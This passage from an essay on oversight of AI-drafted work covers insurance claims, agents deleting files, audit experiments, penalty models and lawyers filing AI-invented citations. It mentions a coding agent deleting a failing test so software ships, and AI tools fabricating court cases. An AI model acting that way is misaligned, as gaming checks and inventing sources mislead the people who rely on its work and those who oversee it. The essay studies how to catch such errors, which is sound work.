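| Error | Whom it can harm | What approval can count as | Separate check needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim prices old items as new | Insurer | Authorisation and responsibility | Yes |
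| Claim leaves out a damaged item | Claimant | Consent, if she can see the full list | No |
| Agent deletes photographs the user wanted to keep | User | Consent, if the prompt identifies them | No |
| Agent deletes a folder that colleagues also need | User and colleagues | Authorisation, if she may delete it, and responsibility | Yes |

### The insurance claim

The insurer should describe the claimant's approval as authorisation, not as a review. "The claimant approved this claim" is accurate, whereas "a human reviewed this claim" suggests a check that may never have happened.

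Evidence that approvers catch errors has to be about the kind of error that matters. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, claimants corrected 40 percent of all errors but none of the overstatements, so the 40 percent rate would mislead an insurer worried about overpaying.

A claimant who approves a draft list that omits her rug accepts the risk that the list is incomplete. She hasn't consented to give up the rug's value, because she didn't know the list left it out. The insurer should let her add the rug later instead of treating her approval as a waiver.

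### An agent that deletes the user's own files

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on her laptop, and it proposes to delete a folder of photographs. If nobody else would miss them, her approval can count as consent, provided the agent tells her which folder it would delete, roughly what is in it and whether she could recover it. A prompt like "Clean up unused files?" is too vague. Her consent covers only that folder, so the agent would have to ask again before deleting another.

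A user may carelessly approve even a clear prompt if it is her fiftieth of the day. The designer can reduce the damage by having the agent move files to a recoverable bin for 30 days, so that the user can restore anything she deletes by mistake. She can then accept the risk herself, without a second person looking through her photographs.

It is harder to decide whether the loss would be hers alone. The laptop may belong to her employer, or the folder may hold the only copy of data that a colleague needs. Even deleting her own file could harm someone else. If the user is the claimant with the burst pipe, the folder might contain the only photograph showing that her sofa was worn out before the flood. Deleting it could cost the insurer money, so her approval would no longer be enough.

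## Giving the check to someone who does not gain

If an error could harm someone other than the approver, and nobody has shown that approvers catch such errors, the designer needs another check. For the burst-pipe claim, the insurer could hire a reviewer with no stake in the result. It could also have its own staff examine the claim, since the insurer loses money if it overpays, or compare the claim with shop and bank records. In each case, the AI would still draft the claim and the claimant would still approve it.

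A disinterested reviewer is the most widely available option, because anyone with the right skills can read a claim. But the insurer has to pay for every review. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, claimants leave in 50 overstatements and 10 omissions of $3,000 each. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of both would save the insurer $90,000 on the overstatements and cost it $18,000 in payments for omitted items. Reviewing every claim saves the insurer money if each review costs less than $72. The insurer would save even more with a reviewer who never mentioned omissions, so it has a reason to choose someone who isn't neutral.

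### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to send the regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happened when factories no longer chose or paid their auditors.

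The old system had rules meant to keep audits honest. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly $800. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

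The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. The rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, whatever the report contained.
- Engineering colleges that did not audit these plants repeated 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
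- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks, and ranged from about $700 to $1,050.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also visited some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. The table gives the share of dust and soot readings from boiler smoke that were between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit.

| Plants | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Back-check readings just under the limit |
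|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported 7 percent of these readings as over the limit, while the back-checks found 59 percent over it. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. An auditor who never took a sample could apparently write down a figure just inside the limit, whether the plant was clean or dirty.

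Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut such false readings by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. So the improvement can't have come only from recruiting more honest auditors.

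The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the four economists' research network, reports a 28 percent fall. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a reading was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 percent where it was over ten times the limit.

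The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. Very high readings from a few plants in the comparison group raise the estimate, and capping the top 1 percent of readings lowers it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine, because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

By a tentative estimate, the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly to people who breathe the air and use the water. An organisation that pays for independent review may also find that most of the benefit goes to others.

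### Which parts of the reform can be separated

All the treated plants got the same package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment and back-checks each contributed. The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when someone checks a sample of their work. If nobody checks, an auditor can keep the higher fee and invent the readings as before.

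There is weaker evidence on two of the parts. Reported pollution at the treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. That suggests the bonus helped, though the researchers also drew a new allocation of auditors that year. Back-checks may also have had an effect of their own. At plants under the old rules, audit firms reported more accurately if the colleges had recently checked one of their clients, perhaps because the firms realised they could be checked again.

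Gujarat made part of the package permanent in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new guidelines required auditors to be randomly assigned and their work to be double-checked. Software now makes the assignments, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who inspects which plant. Plants pay a fixed price for audits.

The arrangement can still fail. In each of the two years, roughly three in ten plants filed no audit report, a problem that random assignment does not address. Duflo and her co-authors also warn that the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period. Anyone who copies the scheme should therefore rotate the back-checkers as well.

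### Reviewers who lean towards their client

Auditors in Gujarat had an obvious reason to please the plants, and many probably knew their figures were false. A reviewer can also favour a client without knowing it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

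Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms. Half were told that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the other group. The rules gave no clear answer in any of the cases, so the gap shows that the client's identity affected the auditors' judgments, but not which group was right.

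That difference is small, but the auditors were only imagining the client. They also had good reason to guard against bias, because many had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had closed after a criminal conviction, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Some valued the disputed items before seeing the company's figures, but this had no significant effect.

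A second experiment tested whether people could set a client's interests aside when doing so could earn them money. Participants worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. They all read the same information about a company, and the agents advised their clients on its price. Each agent then privately gave the researchers an estimate of the company's value, and earned a $3 bonus if it was within $3 million of a figure set by neutral experts. The experts valued the company at $14 million, while sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents $9.8 million.

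Agents on a fixed fee were biased too, although they gained nothing from a high or low price. The researchers found no significant difference between them and agents whose pay depended on the price or on later business from the client. But with only 56 agents split among three kinds of pay, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. The agents knew that their role had affected them, but they thought it had moved their estimates by less than $1 million.

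In a third experiment, researchers paid every agent a fixed fee and varied how well the agents knew their clients. Sellers' agents still gave higher estimates than buyers' agents, even when they had never met their clients. Overall, sellers' agents averaged $16.5 million and buyers' agents averaged $11.3 million. More than half of the agents bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only a quarter were right.

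These agents had all argued for one side before anyone asked them to be neutral. A person who helped the claimant prepare her list should therefore not also review it, even for a flat fee. The results also suggest that Gujarat's reform might work less well for valuing furniture than for measuring smoke. An auditor who takes a sample and reads an instrument has little room for unconscious bias, but an appraiser has to judge what a worn sofa is worth. Random assignment would stop the claimant or the insurer from choosing a sympathetic appraiser, but an appraiser who gets most of their work from insurers could still see claims as insurers do.

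### Review by the party who would lose

A designer can give the check to someone whose interest is opposite to the approver's, instead of looking for someone with no interest in the result. An insurer examining a claim for furniture is one example. It already has staff who know what furniture costs, and nobody has to pay them extra to care about an overstatement.

Opponents in a lawsuit have a similar reason to check each other's documents, and they have had to check briefs written by AI. AI tools sometimes invent court cases, and a lawyer may file a brief without looking them up. The invented cases make the lawyer's argument look stronger, which hurts the other side.

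Opposing lawyers sometimes catch the error. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a mortgage foreclosure appeal in which the plaintiff's lawyer discovered that the other side had cited six nonexistent cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* recounts a lawsuit against the airline Avianca in which the opposing lawyers and the court challenged at least six invented decisions. The lawyers who had cited those decisions initially stood by them and produced copies, which ChatGPT had also made up.

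Other opponents may miss the errors. In the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land* (2025), 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. According to ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*, the opposing side did not alert the court and seems to have learned of the problem only when the court raised it. It still won the appeal. A party that expects to win on other grounds may see little point in checking every quotation, even though the brief could mislead later readers.

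In another California dispute, over custody of a dog, one lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter. The opposing lawyer replied without questioning them, then drafted an order that cited them as real, and the judge adopted it. When that lawyer's client appealed because of the fake cases, the court held that he had given up that argument, since his own lawyer had put them in the order. He had more reason than anyone to want the error found, but he depended on a lawyer who hadn't checked the citations.

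Looking up a case takes minutes. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that an AI checker caught every nonexistent citation in a test. Lawyers have missed fake citations mostly out of habit. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that lawyers may previously have double-checked an opponent's citations only if something seemed off. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opponents often point out fake cases but that judges sometimes find them first. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these accounts, because fake cases that everyone misses go unreported.

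### When the losing party is a poor check

Some errors harm people who aren't there to object when the output is approved, such as the readers of a biased statistical analysis, or the people who later run into a bug because a coding agent deleted a failing test so that the software would ship on time. Someone has to stand in for them, such as an engineer from another team whom the developer didn't choose.

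When someone does lose from an error, they may not know about it, as the government alleged of patients in the Kaiser case. Others know but seldom appeal, as Cigna predicted of patients whose claims it denied. The organisation that receives a claim may also gain from the error, as the insurers that dealt with The Villages Health did.

An insurer loses from an inflated furniture claim but gains from one that is too low. Its adjusters resemble the buyers' agents who valued a $14 million company at $9.8 million. Suppose an adjuster reviews the 1,000 claims, corrects 30 of the 50 overstatements, ignores the 10 omissions, and wrongly cuts 45 sound claims by $1,000 each. The average claim goes from $120 too high to only $15 too low, but the number of wrong claims rises from 60 to 75, and most of the errors now hurt claimants.

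Letting each side argue for its own figure can help. In the second experiment by Moore and colleagues, the midpoint between the two groups of agents' valuations was $13.7 million, close to the experts' valuation. The two sides had the same information and similar skills, whereas a claimant has less information and skill than a professional adjuster. If both sides know that someone will split the difference, each also has a reason to exaggerate.

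### Records that someone else keeps

Checking a record that someone made for another purpose can settle a question without anyone having to judge it. Tax authorities do this when they compare a tax return with what employers and banks have reported.

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) measured how much tax evasion in Denmark depends on who reports the income. The tax authority took a representative sample of more than 40,000 people, thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The auditors found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported.

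The audits were assigned at random, but types of income were not, so people with a lot of self-reported income, such as the self-employed, may differ from employees in other ways. Audits also probably miss some cash income that can't be traced, which would make the true gap wider. Still, it is hard to attribute the near absence of evasion on income reported by third parties to honesty alone, given how much evasion the auditors found elsewhere.

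For the insurer, the equivalent of an employer's report is a shop's order history or a card company's list of payments. Connecting to a large retailer is expensive, but each comparison after that costs very little. The claimant also gives up some privacy, since a list of her purchases reveals more than the age of her television. The insurer should get her permission first and ask only about items on the claim.

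Records help only with facts that somebody recorded. A shop's records show when she bought the television and what she paid, but not whether it still worked or was in the house when the pipe burst. No shop has a record of a sofa she bought for cash from a neighbour. If claimants learn which items the insurer can match, they may inflate the prices of the others. Bruner and colleagues suspected that taxpayers did something similar, moving their evasion to lines the authority couldn't see.

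The person who keeps a record can also have a reason to falsify it. An employer and an employee can agree to report a lower wage and split the tax they save, and a friendly shopkeeper can backdate a receipt. Even accurate records can mislead if the claimant chooses which ones the insurer receives. She could send the receipt for a new sofa that she later returned and leave out the one for its second-hand replacement. Records should therefore go directly from the shop to the insurer.

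### Who sees what in the $9,000 claim

An insurer could combine the three kinds of check, starting with the cheapest and using the independent appraiser only for items that the other checks cannot settle.

| Step | Who acts | What they see | What they don't see yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft and approve | AI assistant and claimant | Her photographs, receipts and notes | The insurer's records |
| Match | Insurer | The approved claim, and purchase dates and prices sent directly by shops | Nothing withheld |
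| Review unmatched items | Insurer's adjuster | Photographs, descriptions and stated ages | Her prices, until the adjuster has set their own |
| Reply | Claimant | The records, the adjuster's prices and the reasons for them | The appraiser's identity |
| Settle disputes | Appraiser drawn at random from a panel | The evidence for each disputed item | Either side's price |
| Back-check | Another appraiser, for a sample of cases | The same evidence | The first appraiser's price |

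The claimant approves her list before she sees the shops' records, so she can't tell which items the insurer is unable to match. She sees the records afterwards because they may be wrong, and she is the person most likely to notice. Hiding her prices from the adjuster is easy but may not achieve much, because auditors who made their own valuations first were no stricter. The appraisers receive a flat fee from a fund that many insurers pay into, and no insurer can remove an appraiser from the panel for being generous.

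Suppose that $1,800 of the $3,000 overstatement concerns a television and a washing machine, and that the shops still have the orders. Matching the claim to those orders corrects both without argument. The other $1,200 concerns the sofa, which the AI priced at $1,500 although it was worth $300. No shop has a record of it. The adjuster sees the worn fabric in the photograph and offers $100, which reduces the claim to $5,800, or $200 less than the evidence supports.

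The claimant can now ask for an appraisal, but she may decide that $200 isn't worth another month of waiting. If an appraisal costs $150, the insurer won't want to pay for one on every old sofa. Adjusters could learn that small cuts go unchallenged, so appraisers should also examine a random sample of claims that nobody disputed.

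## Making it costly to accept a flawed output

At $150 each, appraisals are too expensive to get for every old sofa, so many claims will still depend on what the claimant chose to send. The claimant also has to remain the approver, because only she can decide to make the claim. For those claims, the insurer can change only what happens afterwards: how often it audits, how much she loses if an audit finds an overstatement, and whether she pays for errors she didn't notice.

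### How often to audit

In the earlier model, an overstatement is worth $3,000 to the claimant. An audit that finds it costs her $10,000, repayment included, and knowingly sending it costs her the equivalent of $1,000 in guilt. With an audit probability of q, she corrects an overstatement she has noticed if

10,000q + 1,000 > 3,000,

which means q must exceed 20 percent. Looking for one costs her $20 of effort, and pays only if

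0.1 × 0.8 × (10,000q − 3,000) > 20,

which means q must exceed 32.5 percent. At a rate between the two, she would correct an inflated price that happened to catch her eye but would not go through her receipts to find one. An insurer that audits 5 percent of claims would have to audit six and a half times as many to make her look.

Both rates assume that every audit of an overstated claim finds the overstatement. If audits find it only 60 percent of the time, the insurer has to audit 54 percent of claims to make looking worthwhile for the claimant. She also has to know the audit rate, since she responds to what she believes about audits.

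A larger penalty can substitute for more audits. At a 5 percent audit rate, the approver corrects an overstatement she knows about if the penalty for being caught is more than $40,000, and checks for overstatements if it is more than $65,000. Few people would consider penalties that large fair for overstating the value of a sofa on a claim worth $6,000.

Repayment alone is a weak deterrent. If an audit only makes the approver return the $3,000, she corrects an overstatement she knows about only when more than two-thirds of claims are audited, and even then only because of her conscience. She never has a reason to look for errors, because even a certain audit would only take back money that wasn't hers.

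### Errors the claimant did not notice

The second rate depends heavily on what she pays for an overstatement she never saw. In every row of the table, she pays $10,000 for an error she knew about, and only the rule for errors she didn't know about changes.

| If an audit finds an error she hadn't noticed, she loses | Audit rate above which she corrects a known error | Audit rate above which she looks |
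|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 20% | 32.5% |
| $5,000 | 20% | 65% |
| $3,000 (repayment only) | 20% | No rate is high enough |
| $10,000 if she didn't look, $3,000 if she looked and missed it | 20% | About 28% |

The first row is strict liability, under which the signer pays for an error whether or not she knew about it. The third penalizes only errors she knew about, which rewards her for not looking, though it seems the fairest rule. At a 5 percent audit rate, an overstatement she hasn't seen is worth $2,850 to her, and one she has seen is worth $1,500 after the risk of a penalty and the guilt, so finding it costs her $1,350. At a 25 percent audit rate, she would correct it if she found it, so finding it would cost her $2,250. The higher audit rate therefore leads her to correct errors she finds but gives her a stronger reason not to look for them.

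The last row is a negligence rule, which punishes her for failing to check. It needs slightly fewer audits than strict liability because checking protects her even when she misses something. It also spares people who tried. But the insurer has to find out whether she checked, and a ticked box labelled "I have checked this" is poor evidence.

### Auditing the risky claims

To reach a rate of 32.5 percent by picking claims at random, the insurer would audit 325 out of every 1,000. It can manage with fewer if it has some idea where the overstatements are. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 drafts overstate the claim, and that a set of warning signs (an unusually high price, a total that rose after the claimant merely reworded her request) flags 200 drafts, including 40 of those 50. The insurer audits 40 percent of flagged claims and 5 percent of the rest. A claimant who doesn't know whether her draft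 would be flagged then faces an audit probability of

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%

if it contains an overstatement. That is enough to make her look, and it takes 80 + 40 = 120 audits.

The saving disappears if she can work out the warning signs. If she learns that the insurer flags any item priced above $1,000, she can lower the sofa's price from $1,500 to $990, and the remaining overstatement faces a 5 percent audit rate. Participants in Fonseca and Grimshaw's tax experiment could similarly escape a warning by entering exactly 40,000. The insurer should keep the signs private and change them from time to time. The 40 random audits help the insurer find what its flags miss, though they don't deter anyone who knows she is unflagged.

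Targeting also puts most of the burden on people who did nothing wrong. Of the 200 flagged drafts, 160 contain no overstatement, and some belong to people who simply own expensive furniture. If the threat of an audit makes claimants check their drafts, the auditors will find almost nothing. A manager may then conclude that the audits are a waste of money and cut them, which would remove the claimants' reason to check.

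### Lawyers who file invented cases

Lawyers who use AI to write briefs provide a real test of holding the approver liable. A lawyer must sign the brief and is responsible for its contents, but also gains from a draft that is quick to produce and supports the client. The opponent has a reason to check the brief, and the judge may check it too.

Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Damien Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026. In December 2025 it held 690, up from 149 that June, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The number of cases dated to each quarter then fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. These figures may still rise as Charlotin adds older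 cases. He added about 150 entries between 10 October and late November, more than the 117 dated to the fourth quarter, so some must have been older.

Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. The legal data company Vaquill downloaded it in October and counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64 percent of 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents to people without a lawyer and 18 percent to lawyers.

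The typical money penalty is small. Vaquill found a dollar figure above $1 in 158 of the 587 American lawyers' entries, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204, and a professional sanction in 116. These amounts mix fines with orders to pay the other side's legal fees, which can be much larger. In *Harboring No Hallucinations*, Rodriguez (2026) found individual fines of $250 to $7,500 in American federal courts, but describes one lawyer who had to pay opponents $85,568 for time spent on filings with invented material in four related cases. An Ontario lawyer had to pay the profession's regulator $31,150 in costs. An expert quoted in the Law Times article *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) described this as the largest award of its kind in Canada.

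### What the courts punish

American federal courts mostly apply something close to the negligence rule. Rule 11, which covers papers filed in federal civil cases, requires a "reasonable inquiry" into the law and facts. If the opponent asks for sanctions, the judge considers what a reasonable lawyer would have done, so an honest belief that the cited cases were real is no defence.

Federal appeals courts disagree about the standard for sanctions when judges raise the matter on their own initiative. Most still ask what was reasonable, Rodriguez reports, but three require conduct "akin to" contempt of court, and the Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires bad faith. Under that rule, a judge imposed no sanction on David Schwartz, a lawyer who cited three invented cases in a filing for Michael Cohen. Cohen had supplied the cases, and Schwartz assumed another lawyer had found them. The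 judge called his conduct at most "extreme carelessness." Schwartz would have been in far more trouble if he had looked the cases up and filed them anyway. This is the incentive in the third row of the table.

A bad-faith standard can still cover someone who avoids finding out whether the output is wrong. In the Avianca case, also in New York, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He based his finding of bad faith on "acts of conscious avoidance," as quoted in Charlotin's entry, and on false statements to the court. He had evidence of avoidance because the lawyers kept defending the cases they had cited after others had challenged them. An insurer will rarely have comparable evidence against a claimant who glanced at a total and clicked to approve it.

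Rule 11 also gives a lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct a paper after the opponent gives notice of a motion for sanctions. This gets mistakes fixed quickly, but a lawyer caught by the opponent avoids sanctions under the rule by acting in that time. Rodriguez would remove this protection for invented cases and let judges award fees more easily.

Several courts have tied the penalty to how the lawyer responded to the error. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent American cases involving lawyers. Nearly every very serious error brought a serious consequence, but such consequences were markedly less common when the lawyer promptly admitted the problem, and more common when the lawyer blamed someone else or gave a misleading explanation. The admission may not explain the whole difference, because lawyers who admit their errors may also have made less blameworthy ones.

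An insurer could copy the discount but limit it to claimants who correct their claims before anyone contacts them. A claimant could then avoid the full penalty by coming forward early, but would still face it if she waited until the auditor called. Offering the discount for confessing after that call would give her less reason to fear an audit.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, expects lawyers to do more than check that a case exists. In an order quoted by the law firm Steptoe, it wrote that a competent and diligent lawyer "must also read and reason". A claimant who confirmed that she owned every item on the list, but didn't look at the prices, would not meet that standard.

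### Why the cases continued

One federal judge wrote in 2025 that earlier sanctions had "evidently failed to act as a deterrent", and Rodriguez largely agrees. A hypothetical example shows how that could happen. Suppose checking every citation in a brief takes $600 of a lawyer's time and would find any invented case. Suppose also that someone else notices half of the invented cases that lawyers file. With a $3,000 fine, filing an invented case costs the lawyer $1,500 on average, so checking pays only if she thinks the brief is at least 40 percent likely to contain one. If fee awards, lost clients and embarrassment bring the total cost of being caught to $60,000, checking pays when she thinks that likelihood is above 2 percent.

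So the typical fine is too small to deter lawyers from accepting flawed output by itself, and much depends on what else they expect to lose. Some lawyers didn't seem to change their behavior even after being caught. According to the New York State Bar Association, many of the 23 fake citations in a New York appeal appeared after counsel had learned of the problem. The lawyer told the court that 90 percent of the citations were accurate. The court imposed a $5,000 sanction.

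Ignorance is a better explanation for the early cases. The Avianca lawyers didn't realise that ChatGPT could make up a decision, and no penalty can influence a person who thinks the chance of an error is zero. Ignorance explains less in 2026, after three years of publicity, except perhaps among people without a lawyer who go to court only once in their lives.

The number of AI-assisted filings has also grown, so cases could multiply even if each user became more careful. Rodriguez cites a 2025 survey in which 54 percent of lawyers at private American firms used generative AI at work. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96 percent of law students in summer jobs at firms used it, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Better searching may also have raised the count, since Charlotin started his database only in April 2025 and people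 now refer cases to him. eDiscovery Today objects that better searching should also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. That is a fair point, but few judges were looking for invented cases then, and the database contains only what judges wrote about.

None of this proves that sanctions fail, because nobody knows how many invented cases lawyers would have filed without them. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) calls the 719 cases then known "a drop in the ocean" of American litigation. Charlotin now says there aren't that many such cases, all things considered.

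Science gives a rough comparison with law, since scientific authors seldom face an opponent who looks up their references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that papers in four large online collections contained 146,932 invented references in 2025, and that moderation and journal review caught only a fraction of such errors. But the two totals can't show that lawyers are more careful than scientists, because Yin's study audited the references themselves, while Charlotin counts the cases that reached a judge's written decision.

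The recent fall is not clear evidence that sanctions work either. Charlotin attributes it largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, the penalties had little effect, and lawyers who find fewer invented cases in their drafts have less reason to check for the ones that remain.

Without a comparison group, I would be guessing about these explanations, but growing use, better searching and modest fines can together account for the rise even if lawyers do not ignore penalties.

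### Paying loan officers for loans that are repaid

Experiments can isolate the effect of consequences better than court records can. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2015) tested different pay schemes on commercial bank loan officers. High-powered incentives tied an officer's pay strongly to how loans turned out, so bad loans were costly to the officer. These incentives led officers to put more effort into screening applications and to make more profitable decisions.

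The result is roughly the reverse of what happened at the two banks described earlier, where officers paid by volume made riskier loans. The settings differ too much to compare effect sizes, but in both, decisions shifted in the direction the incentives favored.

Deferred pay and limited liability, both common in loan officers' contracts, weakened the incentives in the experiment. Deferred pay delayed the consequences for the officer, and limited liability capped what the officer could lose. Insurance audits are likely to have both problems, because an audit may come months after the payment, when the claimant may have no money left to recover. Career concerns and personality also affected how officers behaved, although the response to incentives didn't vary with the traits that Cole and colleagues examined.

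A designer who copies only the penalty will give approvers a reason to reject everything. A loan officer who loses $100 for each bad loan and earns nothing for a good one does best by refusing every applicant. Paying the officer according to how the loans perform avoids this because the officer also gains by approving sound applications.

### When the penalty falls in the wrong place

The claimant can refuse sound outputs too, by dropping items that she can't prove. Suppose she really did own a sofa worth $300, bought for cash, and the insurer audits 32.5 percent of claims. If an auditor would wrongly call the price inflated one time in ten, including the sofa exposes her to an expected loss of

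0.325 × 0.1 × $10,000 = $325.

She is better off leaving it out. The insurer then saves $300 that it owed her, and nothing in its figures looks wrong. It would help to reduce the penalty for disputed valuations and keep the full penalty for prices that her own receipts contradict.

Penalties can also make people hide that they used AI, or hide the errors they found. One American judge allowed lawyers to use only the AI built into standard legal research services. A lawyer falsely certified that he had complied and filed a brief citing invented cases, according to a court order reposted by Spill. In Colorado, a lawyer discovered the fake cases in his filing before a hearing, said nothing to the judge and then blamed an intern. Vaquill reports that he was suspended for a year and a day and served 90 days. Neither case shows how common concealment is. But if an insurer audits claimants more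 often because they admit to using AI, they will paste the AI's draft into the form and say they wrote it, and the insurer will lose the record of earlier attempts.

Some penalties fall on people who took precautions. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* argues that a court went too far in penalizing lawyers at a prominent firm that had written AI policies and an AI committee. The firm's motions did not misstate the law, and the invented citations caused the other side no substantive harm. A 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* reported that even research products sold to lawyers invented material at rates of 17 to 33 percent, though newer versions may do better. Still, having a policy doesn't guarantee that anyone checks, and somebody at the firm could have looked up the cases.

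Courts can make finer distinctions than a fixed penalty allows. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway.

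A penalty must also be one the person can pay. In November 2026, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer over four invented cases and other misconduct. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she already owed more than $647,000 in judgments. With that debt, another fine would hardly have mattered to her. In New York, a judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, after he gave them what the judge called the "runaround", according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

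If the claimant has only $5,000 that anyone could collect, a penalty of $10,000 or $100,000 deters her no more than a $5,000 penalty would. She then corrects an overstatement she knows about only if the audit rate is above 40 percent, and looks for one only if it is above 65 percent. Courts can suspend a lawyer who can't pay, but the claimant has no licence to suspend.

The insurer could avoid having to collect money from the claimant by auditing before it pays and rejecting the whole claim if it finds an overstatement. The claimant would then lose both the $3,000 overstatement and the $6,000 she was owed, so checking the AI's output would be in her financial interest once the insurer audited more than about 36 percent of claims. But this rule would also deny a family any payment for a flooded house because an AI overpriced a sofa.

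## Using automated checks and required evidence

An insurer has less need to threaten the claimant with penalties if the software holds back unsupported prices before the claim goes out. An automated check can run on every draft, whether or not the claimant wants it, and costs far less than an audit. The check can be a fixed rule, a requirement to attach evidence to each amount, a second AI that reviews the draft, or a drafting model that leaves out any figure it can't support.

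In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends checking each kind of error with the simplest mechanism that can detect it. Jarmak also warns that a review can record a rejection without blocking the action. For example, a red warning beside the sofa's price doesn't block the claim if the claimant can still press "send". A warning may be enough for an omitted item, because she wants the money for it, but the software has to block an overstated price.

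### Matching each amount to a receipt or valuation

Suppose the insurer's rule is that no amount may exceed what its evidence supports. The table applies it to the three overpriced items.

| Item | Price in the draft | Evidence | Amount the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | $1,600 | Receipt, worth $500 after a deduction for age | $500 |
| Washing machine | $1,100 | Receipt, worth $400 after a deduction for age | $400 |
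| Sofa | $1,500 | Photograph only | Nothing until she adds a valuation or accepts a default |

For the television, the software opens the linked receipt, reads the price and date, deducts for age and replaces $1,600 with $500. It does the same for the washing machine, which brings the claim down to $7,200. The software can detect that nothing supports the $1,500 claimed for the sofa, but it can't determine what the sofa was worth. The claimant can pay for an appraisal or accept a default that the insurer publishes for used sofas without papers. With a default of $250, the claim comes to $5,950, which is $50 less than she is owed, but she avoids paying $150 for an appraisal.

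A fixed rule costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result however the request is worded. But the rule compares only the figures it receives. If the drafting AI misreads a $500 receipt as $1,500 and also supplies the figure for comparison, the rule compares $1,500 with $1,500 and finds no mismatch. A separate program should therefore read the receipts.

The rule misses omissions too, because an item that isn't on the list has no price to check. The software can catch some of these by requiring every receipt the claimant uploads to match an item on the list, or asking her to explain why it doesn't. This keeps the insurer's search from being one-sided, as Kaiser's allegedly was when it looked only for diagnoses that brought in money.

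### A second AI that reads the receipts

A second AI could make the comparisons that need judgement, such as whether a receipt for a "grey three-seater" refers to the sofa in the photograph. It should receive the photographs, the receipts and the policy's terms, but not the claimant's request for a high payout or the first AI's reasons for its prices.

Lijo's October 2026 experiment with financial briefs shows how much the result depends on the reviewer's effort. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, needed nine lookups to check every figure in a brief. In one part, Lijo fixed the number of lookups and gave the reviewer 25 briefs with a planted error for each number tested.

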